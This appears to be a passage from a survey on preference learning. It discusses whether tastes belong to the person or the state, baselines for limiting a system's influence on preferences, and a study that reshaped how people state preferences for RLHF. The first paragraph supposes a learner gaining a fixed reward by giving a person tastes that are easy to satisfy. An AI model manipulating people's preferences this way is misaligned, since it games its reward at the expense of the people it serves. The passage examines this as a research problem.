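It also isn't always clear whether something is part of the person or part of the world. Suppose the expert prefers the kitchen when it is hungry. Hunger could be part of the state, with a fixed reward for eating when hungry, or part of $\theta$, with a reward that changes. Carroll and colleagues point out that moving $\theta$ into the state doesn't settle which influence is acceptable. If tastes were part of the state, a learner could maximise a fixed reward by giving the expert tastes that were easy to satisfy.

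Measuring influence requires a baseline, and the two-door learner has no obvious way to do nothing, because the switch always has some setting. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences compared with a reference policy, which would depend on the context. For a teaching system, the reference might be a human tutor. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers a whole population rather than one user. A population's values also shift for reasons unrelated to AI, such as generational change.

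A learner ought to follow some changes in preferences. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preferences, such as those that come from working out what one thinks, from changes that a system might reasonably ignore. A learner could handle legitimate changes by giving different weights to different judgements, and random variation by using methods that tolerate noise. To tell them apart, it has to know why the preferences changed, which it may not be able to infer from behaviour alone.

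Even asking people what they want can affect the answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers trained people, or reworded the questions, so that their answers would fit the model a learning algorithm assumed. All the training methods led to more accurate reward functions, and rewording the question alone often helped. The paper treats this as changing how people express their preferences and not what they value, but that can't be verified from the answers alone.
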